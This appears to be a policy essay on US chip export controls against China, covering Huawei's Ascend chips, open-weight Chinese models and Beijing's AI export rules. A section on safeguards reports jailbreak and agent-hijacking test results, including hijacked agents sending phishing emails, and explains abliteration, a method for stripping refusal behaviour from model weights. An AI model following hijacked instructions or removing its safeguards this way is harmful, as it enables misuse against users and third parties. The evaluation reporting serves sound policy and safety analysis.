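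DeepSeek has continued to focus on efficiency. After releasing the finished V4 Pro in August 2026, it released V4.1-Flash on 10 September, a mixture-of-experts model with 552 billion parameters, fewer than V3. The company reported that the model beat Kimi K3 on several tests and two leading American models on some, according to China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026). An update on 17 October was faster and gave shorter answers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026). That same month, the US Department of Homeland Security restricted DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian procurement, according to Brand and Lambert's *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (2026).

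A week after DeepSeek's update, Moonshot's new Kimi K3.1 Pro passed both the updated model and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a widely used index, according to Franzen (2026) in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, more than five times as many as V4.1-Flash.

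## Huawei's chips and the argument from self-reliance

Another Chinese reply to the time-buying argument is that China's chip shortage is temporary and that compute denial will end it sooner. Companies that cannot buy from Nvidia have to buy chips designed and made in China. Their orders pay for research and new factories, and the threat of a complete cut-off gives the Chinese government a reason to hurry. If this is right, China will be short of compute for a few years, after which it will no longer need anything the US can withhold.

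Xiao and the Global Times commentary "Higher walls, stronger innovation" both make this argument. Huawei is the natural test case because it is China's leading designer of AI chips.

### What Huawei's leaders claim

Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, discussed the American restrictions in an interview on the front page of *People's Daily* on 10 June 2025. *Huawei Founder on US v China and Basic Research* (Schneider, 2025) provides an annotated translation. Ren said that the United States had exaggerated Huawei's achievements and that "our single chips are still one generation behind the US". He said Huawei makes up the difference by using "mathematics to compensate for physics", finding gains that do not depend on smaller transistors, and joining many chips in clusters.

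He called worries about chips unnecessary, since clusters already gave results that matched the state of the art, and he predicted that China would break through all blockades. But he never said that the blockade had helped. He expected progress to come from openness, a unified national market and basic research, which receives about 60 billion of the 180 billion yuan Huawei spends on research each year. He thought the real bottlenecks were education and the supply of talent. The interview supports the claim that China can live with the controls, but not the claim that they speed China up.

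Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, also acknowledged the handicap in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025), a speech at Huawei's annual conference, where he repeated a forecast that mainland China "will lag behind in semiconductor manufacturing process nodes for a relatively long time". But a year later, according to 界面新闻's *华为徐直军：昇腾中国市场份额已超英伟达，中国芯片自主化是必然之路* (2026), he told reporters that Ascend, Huawei's series of AI chips, had overtaken Nvidia in the Chinese market and that self-reliance in chips was China's inevitable path. If that path was inevitable, China would have taken it without American controls, so Xu's remark does not show that the controls caused it either.

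Neither man is neutral. Schneider suspects that Huawei and Beijing prefer to understate what Chinese chipmakers can do, so that Washington sees less reason to enforce the controls.

### One chip against another

Huawei's AI chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions. Both have the same logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, but they differ in the memory that supplies those dies with data. The 950PR has slower, cheaper memory and suits the stage at which a model reads a prompt. Huawei designed the 950DT, which has faster memory, for training and for producing answers. Each version can perform 2 quadrillion operations a second (2 PFLOPS) on 4-bit numbers. Nvidia's B300 can perform 13.5 quadrillion, almost seven times as many, according to Epoch AI. On 8-bit numbers, the format DeepSeek used for much of V3's training, the Ascend 950 is about half as fast as Nvidia's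 H100, which went on sale in 2022.

The gap between Huawei's and Nvidia's chips is smaller per dollar. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's 950DT costs about $20,000, half as much as Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips are equal in memory bandwidth per dollar. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read its own memory, and it limits how fast a model can produce text.

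Huawei's chips tend to perform worse against Nvidia's than their specifications suggest, because Nvidia's more mature software keeps more of each chip busy. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers' finding that the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip that year, performed 60% as well as Nvidia's H100. On paper, it had 80% of the H100's processing power.

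Huawei plans to double the arithmetic speed of its chips with each yearly release, and in September 2026 it moved some release dates forward, as 财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026) reported.

| Chip | Speed on 4-bit numbers (PFLOPS) | Launch date given in September 2025 | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 2 | early 2026 | on sale |
| Ascend 950DT | 2 | late 2026 | large systems in testing |
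| Ascend 960 | 4 | late 2027 | first version early 2027, second in the third quarter |
| Ascend 970 | 8 | late 2028 | 2028 |
| Ascend 980 | not stated | not announced | 2029 |

A yearly doubling would be faster than Nvidia's long-run pace. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the speed of Nvidia's datacenter chips on 16-bit numbers had doubled every 1.43 years. But Nvidia's next generation is a larger jump than usual, and Epoch AI expects its advantage over Huawei on 4-bit numbers to reach 17.5-fold in 2027. The Ascend 970 should be the first Huawei chip to come close to Nvidia's B200, from late 2024, which would leave Huawei about four years behind.

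### Many weaker chips

Huawei compensates by linking more chips into groups that work like a single computer, which it calls SuperPoDs. The version it introduced in 2025 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, while Nvidia's equivalent joins 72 chips in one rack. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD is due in late 2026 and is designed to join up to 8,192 chips in 160 cabinets covering 1,000 square metres. Xu said it would deliver 6.7 times the computing power of a rival Nvidia system, using 56.8 times as many processors. By those figures, each Nvidia processor does the work of eight or nine of Huawei's.

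The difficulty is moving data between chips. Inside an Nvidia rack, any chip can send data to any other at full speed. Huawei cannot build such a network for thousands of chips, so it arranges them in layers: 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod of 1,024, and eight pods in the whole system. Neighbouring chips exchange data quickly, but data sent between distant chips passes through shared links that can clog. The system performs well only if software keeps the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips.

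Mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek's suit Huawei's large clusters better than most models do. Each chip can hold a few experts, and the messages between them are small, so the bandwidth of any one link matters less. For training, Huawei cites its own laboratory's simulation of two 100,000-chip clusters, in which the cluster built from SuperPoDs of about 4,000 chips used 2.75 times as much of its theoretical computing power as the one built from ordinary eight-chip servers. Epoch AI thinks Huawei competes best on clusters, but finds too little evidence from real workloads to conclude that they make up for its weaker chips.

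Huawei has shipped more than 1,000 SuperPoDs to over 370 customers, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips as it targets Nvidia* (2026). 芯智讯's *徐直军：华为昇腾中国份额已超英伟达* (2026) reported that a cluster of 256,000 chips is now being deployed and tested. If these are Ascend 950s, the cluster equals about 130,000 H100s in theoretical performance, which is enough for very large training runs.

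Large clusters need more electricity and more optical links, and have more parts that can fail. China can bear the electricity cost better than most countries because it has plenty of cheap power. But matching the 4-bit speed of one rack of 72 B300s takes 486 Ascend 950s, so if Huawei relies on clustering, its problem is making enough chips.

### What holds output back

Export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuits onto silicon, out of China. SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer that makes Huawei's chips, uses older machines and prints the finest layers in several passes, which is slower and leaves more room for error. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The process that Taiwan's TSMC uses for Nvidia's next chips fits 224 million, and Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep a roughly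 twofold lead until 2030. Huawei's Ascend chips also take around eight months to go from blank wafer to finished product, compared with about three for similar processes at TSMC, according to JP Morgan estimates reported by Tom's Hardware.

Yield is the share of dies that work. If defects fall at random with density D, a die of area A escapes them all with probability

Y = e^(−D·A),

so yield falls steeply as dies get larger. Epoch AI gives the example of a phone chip of 137 square millimetres with a yield of 70%. At the same defect density, a die of 800 square millimetres would have a yield of 12%. The formula gives 18% for the 665-square-millimetre dies of the Ascend 910C and 35% for the 400-square-millimetre dies of the 950. SMIC's true yields are not public, but this probably explains why Huawei made its 2026 chip smaller. By the measure that McGuire uses, it is also less powerful than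 its predecessor.

Memory is currently the tightest limit on Huawei's production of AI chips. Fast AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory dies placed right beside the logic. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues identified this memory as the bottleneck in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (September 2025). Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks before American controls on this memory took effect around the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. China's main producer, CXMT, is only beginning to make the memory in quantity. Huawei has designed around the shortage. Epoch AI believes that its 950PR chip uses more ordinary memory, which saves the scarce stacks for the 950DT.

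The last obstacle is software. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is years behind it. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and went back to Nvidia. The controls do help Huawei improve its software, because developers who have to use Ascend find its faults and some contribute fixes. Huawei has open-sourced much of CANN, and outsiders now account for 61% of its developers. The community is still small, with about 5,270 active members a month.

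### Huawei's output and the 4% estimate

Huawei shipped about 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and was on course for 805,000 in 2025, according to SemiAnalysis estimates reported by The Decoder. Proponents of the self-reliance argument expect such rapid growth, but much of the growth up to 2025 came from smuggling and stockpiling. Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million logic dies from TSMC by getting around the controls, and a teardown of the 910C found South Korean memory beside the TSMC dies.

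The output of 2026 says more about self-reliance. Epoch AI's central estimate is 1.5 million chips:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | ordinary memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | foreign stacks, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

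About two thirds of these chips could have been made with Chinese memory. The total is nearly double that of 2025, but computing power has grown more slowly because a 950 is slower than a 910C. Measured by speed, the 1.5 million chips are equivalent to 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's output that year.

That ratio is just under 4%, the figure for 2026 that Anthropic cited in *2028*, alongside a forecast of 2% for 2027. Anthropic attributed its numbers to an analysis of the two companies' roadmaps. They match McGuire's, including the unit of measurement, but his come from a scenario he calls very aggressive, in which Huawei makes 2 million AI chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. His central scenario assumes half as many Huawei chips in every year, which implies about 2% in 2026 and 1% in 2027. Anthropic thus quoted the figures most favourable to Huawei without saying so,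 although the central ones would have made its case look stronger. McGuire's caution was justified, since Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, the number he assumed in the aggressive scenario.

The estimate compares two companies, but each country has other chipmakers. Tom's Hardware reported that Cambricon, Huawei's main domestic rival, aims to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026. Cambricon competes with Huawei for SMIC's wafers, though. Google makes millions of its own chips. McGuire thinks counting all the chipmakers would widen the American advantage.

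Huawei's small output relative to Nvidia's does not refute the self-reliance argument, though. Huawei's production can grow quickly and still fall as a share of Nvidia's if Nvidia's grows faster. The argument is that Chinese output grows faster with the controls than it would have without them, so testing it requires an estimate of what China would have produced without the controls.

### How much the controls added

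Much of China's push for self-reliance in chips predates the export controls of October 2022. Anthropic points out that Beijing had launched its Made in China 2025 strategy and a national chip investment fund years before. Huawei released its first Ascend chip and the first version of CANN in 2018, and in 2019 it began research on the technology that links its SuperPoDs. Washington had also already barred Huawei from acquiring advanced components in 2019, according to Fortune (2025), and cut it off from TSMC in 2020. Those measures may have pushed Huawei toward self-reliance more than any later US measure on AI.

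Memory chips offer better evidence that the recent controls added to China's push for self-reliance. CXMT devoted about 5,000 wafers a month to high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis expects 100,000 by 2028. This expansion follows the American ban on selling such memory to China, which left Huawei needing a Chinese supplier. A worldwide shortage would have given CXMT reason to enter the business anyway, so the ban does not explain all of the expansion. Kyle Chan, who testified to a congressional committee in April 2026, said that American controls had "stimulated China's own semiconductor development efforts" and prompted a drive for a nearly complete domestic supply chain.

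Charles Sun's *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* (2026), published by the legal site Lawfare in May, cites Chan's testimony and explains how the stimulus might work. Sun describes a loop in which controls make foreign chips scarce, so Chinese companies depend more on domestic compute, which the state subsidises. This dependence gives them a reason to adopt the state's priorities. To earn more support, they acquire new capabilities by any available route, including distillation, and Washington responds with tighter controls. Sun calls adopting the state's priorities "alignment", a sense of the word unrelated to AI safety.

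The subsidies openly favour domestic chips. One development zone in Beijing refunds 40% of a company's computing costs if it uses them and 30% if it does not. Hangzhou refunds 30% and 20%. In the Beijing scheme, a user of domestic chips pays 60% of the bill instead of 70%, a saving of about 14%. That would hardly tempt anyone who could freely buy a B300, which does 3.4 times as much arithmetic for the money. The subsidy works because the controls have taken the better chip off the market, which supports Sun's view that the two policies reinforce each other.

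Sun describes demand, however, and doesn't estimate how many extra chips result. He accepts that controls have raised Chinese costs and preserved part of the American lead. He also says the loop holds only while domestic hardware is good enough to train competitive models. He thinks it still is, and cites the analyst Lennart Heim, who argues that training a frontier model takes only a fraction of a country's compute. Heim's point counts against the time-buying argument whether or not the loop exists, because a country short of chips can still devote enough of them to training one model. The shortage has more effect on experiments and on serving customers.

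Extra demand does little for Huawei, which already sells all the AI chips it can make. Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, while Nvidia puts its own share of the Chinese market at zero. Yet Huawei admits that it cannot meet demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026), and Xu said that supplies of the 950PR were "not very large". More customers would mean longer waits for chips, though they could raise output later, because a full order book makes it safer to build factories. But Beijing now provides part of that security itself by limiting imports of Nvidia's chips.

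The effect also depends on what Washington denies. A ban on finished chips gives Huawei customers, while a ban on lithography machines and memory stops it from supplying them. A proposal published by Brookings, the American think tank, would let Nvidia and AMD sell China highly capable chips, though not the best, to weaken its motive for speeding up its own. If Huawei's growth slowed after such sales, that would support the self-reliance argument. The Chinese cloud executive whom Anthropic quotes dismissed the idea that imports would slow self-sufficiency. If the executive is right, denying chips does not speed it up much either, though as a buyer of Nvidia's chips the executive has reason to play down the effect of imports.

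Denial has also pushed Huawei towards a new technique, which it calls LogicFolding. Since SMIC cannot print smaller transistors, Huawei plans to stack layers of logic. Its first stacked phone chip, in 2026, has 54% more transistors per unit area than its predecessor. American controls do not cover most of the machines that bond the layers. Stacking large, hot AI chips is much harder, and Huawei does not expect to do so before 2030. Nvidia will probably have stacked chips with smaller transistors in 2028.

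### When faster growth would overtake

Suppose that controls cut China's yearly supply of compute from 100 units to 20, but that supply then triples each year when it would otherwise have doubled. The two paths meet when 20 × 3ᵗ = 100 × 2ᵗ, which gives

t = ln 5 / ln 1.5 ≈ 4 years.

Chips stay in use for several years, so the running total matters as well. It takes about a year longer to cross.

| Years after the controls | Yearly supply without controls | Yearly supply with controls | Running total without controls | Running total with controls |
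|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| 1 | 200 | 60 | 300 | 80 |
| 2 | 400 | 180 | 700 | 260 |
| 3 | 800 | 540 | 1,500 | 800 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 1,620 | 3,100 | 2,420 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 4,860 | 6,300 | 7,280 |

The result is very sensitive to the growth rate. If the controls raise yearly growth from 2-fold to 2.5-fold, supply takes 7 years to catch up, but if they raise it only to 2.2-fold, it takes 17 years.

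Two of the example's numbers are close to reality. China accounted for 20–25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls, according to McGuire. A fifth of Nvidia's output in 2026 would equal 4.6 million H100s, and Huawei's output is 19% of that. Epoch AI also estimates that Nvidia's production will roughly double each year until 2028. The tripling is doubtful. If it had begun in October 2022, Chinese supply would have caught up around October 2026, and it has not.

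Huawei's production of chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory is growing at nearly that speed, from a very low base. It could reach the equivalent of about 120,000 H100s in 2026 and just under a million in 2028. Nvidia's output would be about 200 times as large in 2026 and 100 times as large in 2028. If the ratio kept halving every two years, Huawei would reach a fifth of Nvidia's output, roughly what China might have bought, in about 2037. Other Chinese chipmakers would bring that date forward a little, as would more chips like the 950PR that don't use the scarce memory.

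Epoch AI also considers a much more optimistic case, in which Chinese memory production grows 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. Huawei could then make the equivalent of 12–18 million H100s in 2030, less than a fifth of what Nvidia should produce in 2028. Epoch AI made these forecasts when the Ascend 960 was due in late 2027. The earlier launch may improve them slightly, but it would not fix the memory shortage.

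On these figures, China's compute under export controls would not overtake what it would have had without them until after 2030, the latest date that Amodei gave for the critical period. An American developer who expects the most dangerous systems by 2030 can therefore accept the self-reliance argument and still favour denial.

The self-reliance argument is harder to dismiss for someone who expects dangerously powerful AI systems in the late 2030s. By then, the controls might have led China to build a larger chip industry than it otherwise would have, and each month the United States slowed down for safety would use up a larger share of its lead.

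## Open-weight models as an answer to chip denial

While Huawei works to make more chips, Chinese developers can ease the shortage by letting other people run their models. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model, and whoever downloads them supplies the hardware. Airbnb, the American home-rental company, runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on the servers of US-based providers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), testers ran a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, on Nvidia H200s, B200s and B300s. Z.ai would have needed a licence to buy those chips itself, because it is on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations whose access to US technology is restricted.

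Open release therefore relieves the shortage of chips for serving customers but not for training, which developers must still do on chips they own or rent.

### Why companies give models away

The developer gives up revenue in return for users, a reputation and free engineering. Bot Mutiny reported that Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash had paid Chinese developers nothing. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) compares the strategy to Android, whose openness drew many companies to one phone platform. The paper also examines 1,981 American and Chinese open-weight models on a public leaderboard, of which 189 were official releases and the rest were outsiders' adaptations. The best adaptations repeatedly matched or beat the originals, especially among small models. The original developer can learn from these adaptations,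 but so can its rivals.

Investors do not seem to mind that the models are free. According to CAISI, Z.ai's revenue was only $105 million in 2025, but it had doubled every year since 2022, and the company's market value rose from $7 billion at its listing in January 2026 to $65 billion by July. A company can build a reputation with free models, then sell access to versions it hosts itself or charge the largest users. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, found that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. It also reported that leading Chinese developers are sustaining heavy losses, helped by state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute.

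None of these motives depends on export controls. A company that trails the leader has good reason to undercut it, and rivals can't easily beat a free model on price. Similarly, Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, said China's leaders had turned to open models because the country is weaker at the frontier (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

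Chinese officials also present openness as a form of international cooperation. Jin and colleagues report that Xi Jinping, in a speech opening the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference, urged all countries to support open-source AI, cooperate and share. Officials portray China as sharing AI while the United States hoards it, and Chinese diplomats add that free models help poorer countries. Xiao's warning about the power of a few American companies relies on a similar contrast.

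The contrast conflates government policy with company decisions. The US controls described so far restrict chips and the machines that make them, while the company that built a model usually decides whether to keep it closed. Some American companies release weights, among them Meta with Llama, Google with Gemma and OpenAI with gpt-oss. Beijing's support for open source also predates the chip controls, appearing in the "Internet Plus" policy of 2015 and the Five-Year Plan that began in 2021. Jin and colleagues note that both governments favoured open-source AI before the controls escalated. The House Homeland Security Committee quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who described a less generous aim, combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

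### Whether the controls made China more open

Jin and colleagues tried to find out whether Chinese interest in open models rose when American policy tightened. They chose four dates: the CHIPS and Science Act of 9 August 2022, the chip controls of 7 October 2022, their expansion on 17 October 2023, and a further revision on 2 December 2024. Around each date they counted forks on GitHub, the main site for sharing software. A fork is a copy of a project that a developer makes in order to use or change it. For each group of projects g and week t, they took the average number of forks per project and subtracted the average for the week before the event:

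Δ(g, t) = mean forks in week t − mean forks in week −1

For projects related to language models, average weekly forks per project rose by 0.143 among developers whom the study associates with China and by 0.012 among those it associates with the United States. The researchers made the same comparison for other projects to separate a turn to open AI from a general rise in Chinese activity on GitHub. The gap was widest around the controls on advanced chips, as one would expect if the controls mattered.

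This is better evidence of timing than of cause. The study infers a developer's country from the hour of the fork, counting forks up to hour 17 as Chinese and later ones as American. The "Chinese" period therefore lasts 18 hours and, because GitHub records events in Universal Time, includes the whole European working day and the morning in New York. A group that broad also starts with more forks, so equal percentage growth would give it a larger absolute rise. That probably does not account for the twelvefold difference, but it leaves some doubt about whose behaviour the study measured.

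Other events occurred near the chosen dates. If the window runs for five weeks after each date, the last window includes DeepSeek's release of V3 on 26 December 2024, which would have drawn developers to open models regardless of US policy. The CHIPS Act is also an odd choice, since its main purpose was to subsidise chipmaking in the United States.

Forks also show only that developers use open software, not why Alibaba or DeepSeek publish their weights, and that decision is what matters to the political argument. Chinese companies released many more open models after 2022, but the increase may reflect the worldwide boom in language models that followed ChatGPT's release in late November of that year.

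The study also counts papers on six topics related to doing more with less compute, including compression and memory efficiency, and finds that China's output grew relative to America's after the third quarter of 2022. But it compares numbers of papers, not shares of each country's total, and China's AI research was growing faster in general. The paper describes containment only as "associated with" a more open Chinese ecosystem. The controls may well have encouraged a move towards openness that business and earlier policy already favoured, but how much they added is unknown.

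### How open release shortens a lead

The time-buying argument assumes that a leader who handles a dangerous capability carefully can keep it out of other hands for a while. Suppose an American developer builds a model that can break into well-defended computers and keeps it private. If Chinese developers need G months to match it, and then wait d months before they release the weights, the American developer's caution holds the capability back for

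G + d

months. After that anyone can download it, including criminals and governments that have never trained a model.

Something close to this happened in 2026. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April but considered it too dangerous for general release. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits without human help, at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. An exploit is a program that uses a software flaw to break into a system. For this one skill, G + d was about five months, less than scaling01 had predicted for matching Mythos Preview as a whole.

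American developers could have stopped all work in April without delaying the September release, unless Z.ai was learning from their newer models. A long pause at the American frontier gives researchers time to study the next generation of systems, but when the present generation reaches the public depends on the fastest developer willing to publish.

A supporter of compute denial can reply that open release gives Washington more reason to keep chip controls, because the controls lengthen G. If Chinese companies publish most of what they build, every month of delay in China is another month in which only a few companies have a new capability and everyone else can repair their software. This reply is sound, but it defends a gain of only a few months for each new capability, much less than Amodei hoped for in 2025.

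Open weights also help some safety research. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 on its own servers without asking Z.ai for access, and alignment researchers can inspect and modify a downloaded model. With a closed model, they depend on the developer's cooperation. An open release can therefore speed up alignment work while it shortens the time before dangerous systems come into wide use.

### Safeguards that users can remove

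Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt meant to get round that training. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Anthropic relied on this comparison in *2028*. Agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their users' tasks. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

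The results reflect badly on DeepSeek's safety training, but they do not isolate the effect of open weights, since gpt-oss has them too. They also no longer fairly describe the best Chinese models. In July 2026 CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of malicious cyber requests, even under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and that none of the 31 publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it. It still answered more sensitive biological questions than American models did, and it refused none of ten step-by-step exploit development tasks that were worded without open malice.

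Someone who has the weights does not need a clever prompt. In a method called abliteration, the user records the model's internal activity on requests that it refuses and on requests that it answers. The average difference between the two gives a direction r, scaled to length 1, that goes with refusing. The user then replaces each internal state x with

x − (x·r)r

which removes that component, and the model largely stops refusing while keeping most of its other abilities. CAISI cites abliteration as a reason to treat its own results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2. The House Homeland Security Committee puts the price of stripping the safeguards from Z.ai's September model at a few thousand dollars of compute. An American open-weight model that resists 92% of jailbreak attempts has the same weakness.

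Closed models can be jailbroken too, but the company running one can block an account, watch for misuse or fix a fault for every user at once. A company that releases open weights can do none of this for copies on other people's machines, even if it deletes the model from its own site. The committee cites a series of breaches at South Korean banks in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports it cites, the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool for testing computer defences, powered by a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek had no way to switch the model off, though one case cannot show that the attacker would have failed without it.

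### Who uses Chinese models

Chinese media treat foreign demand as a sign that openness is succeeding. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, wrote in October that overseas users were calling for more Chinese open models, according to 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026). Download counts give that claim some support. NIST found that downloads of DeepSeek's models grew by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025. But NIST also found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, a month after its release, had a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek's R1 had at the same age, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss. Downloads are a crude measure of use, because an automated system may fetch the same model repeatedly and a single copy can serve millions of people.

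The best-documented users are American companies. On 20 November 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two House committees, published the results of an investigation begun in April. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) announced the findings under a headline accusing China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models. The investigators' examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Bot Mutiny reported that Airbnb's assistant, built on Qwen, handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. According to Slashdot, Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi.

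The chairs accept that these companies had ordinary business reasons. Chinese models are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best, and the report finds that the United States has no open-weight rival at a comparable price and performance. The report does not establish how widespread the practice is, because much of the use is hard to track. Jin and colleagues also had trouble tracking it. Researchers at American companies write openly about Chinese models, but American patents almost never mention them, perhaps because lawyers advise against it.

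The chairs compare the models to Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later set aside $5 billion to replace. The comparison is weaker than they suggest, because the developer cannot cut off a company that runs downloaded weights on American servers, even if relations with China break down. The risks are hidden flaws or biases in the model, and the lack of future versions if the developer stops publishing. According to Smalley, the report's 12 recommendations include building an American open-weight alternative and barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

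### Beijing's own export controls

By then Beijing had begun to limit what its companies could send abroad. Officials had been discussing restrictions on foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models since June 2026, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The Commerce Ministry led the talks, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu took part. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. An episode of the Trivium China Podcast described Beijing and Washington as each putting pressure on Chinese open models from its own side.

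On 16 October the Commerce and Science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. The draft would prohibit the export of technology for generating malicious code with AI, and of core technology from models trained on the most sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). It would restrict other technologies, including AI that helps to find software vulnerabilities. How the rules apply depends on how a company shares its technology, as a ministry spokesperson explained to Xinhua:

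| Way of sharing AI technology | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Technology already public through open-source release or papers | outside the controls |
| New open-source release | automatic licence |
| Access through a website, app or programming interface | outside the controls |
| Installing a restricted model on the company's own cloud abroad | automatic licence |
| Installing a restricted model elsewhere abroad | ordinary licence |
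| Exporting a prohibited technology | banned |

Under the draft, open-source releases are meant to be approved almost as soon as a company files. Even so, the draft places fewer demands on a company that keeps its weights and sells access than on one that gives the weights away. This makes sense for safety, since a company that hosts its own model can still cut off a dangerous user, but it fits less well with the idea that openness is China's answer to American restrictions.

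The ministry's reasons also resemble American ones. In published answers to reporters, it warned that "non-state actors" could use such technology to attack critical infrastructure, and said the rules would help keep AI under human control. Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, told Global Times that the list would stop others from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced technologies. An executive at a solar company, another industry on the list, praised a strategy of opening up mature technologies while guarding advanced ones. Washington followed much the same logic when it allowed sales of older chips to China and withheld the best.

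Yuyuan Tantian itself asked why a country that stresses openness was suddenly adding export limits, and answered that the list sets boundaries rather than simply restricting AI exports, according to 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026). Early registrations are consistent with this. Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October, and within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had done so and gone ahead with open releases and overseas licensing. MiniMax's registration also covered some models it had not yet released, 财联社 reported.

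Public consultation on the draft closed on 15 November, according to AsiaOne. Its effect on open-weight releases will depend largely on how officials classify general-purpose models that can also find vulnerabilities or write malicious code, as the strongest models can. If such models receive automatic licences, Chinese labs will keep releasing weights largely as they do now, but if officials treat them as restricted or prohibited technology, China will openly release only models it no longer considers sensitive.

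Chinese companies share strong models more freely than most of their American rivals, and the draft has not stopped them. But Beijing now claims the right to decide which AI technologies are too dangerous or too valuable to leave the country, so it can no longer object in principle when Washington does the same. It can still object that the American controls single out China, whereas the ministry says its own list is not aimed at any country.

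Stricter Chinese rules could help the time-buying argument. If Beijing stopped companies from publishing the weights of models that can attack software, d could grow from a few weeks to years, and American caution would keep those capabilities from criminals for longer, though the Chinese government would still have them. Washington can lengthen G by withholding chips, but Beijing and the Chinese companies control d.

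## The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and shared safety norms

Chinese companies and regulators decide how carefully to release China's strongest models, so their safety standards matter to people in other countries. Another rebuttal to the time-buying argument is that denying China compute pushes its developers away from standards that researchers in several countries had begun to share. The clearest example is the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a laboratory with ties to foreign safety researchers, which the US government added to the Entity List in March 2025.

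### The academy and its listing

BAAI opened in 2018 as a non-profit laboratory that would also build up Beijing's AI industry. According to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, it was one of the first organisations in China to develop large language models. Chen's *Beijing research lab says inclusion on export control list undermines global AI* reports that, by BAAI's own count, it has released about 200 open models, which users have downloaded nearly 600 million times.

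BAAI's chairman, Huang Tiejun, has written about machines that surpass humans since 2015. He signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on models larger than GPT-4, though he later said people should build stronger shields instead of dulling the spear. Logogram points out that BAAI has produced little safety research itself, and that Shanghai AI Laboratory has done much of the best Chinese work on testing models for dangerous abilities.

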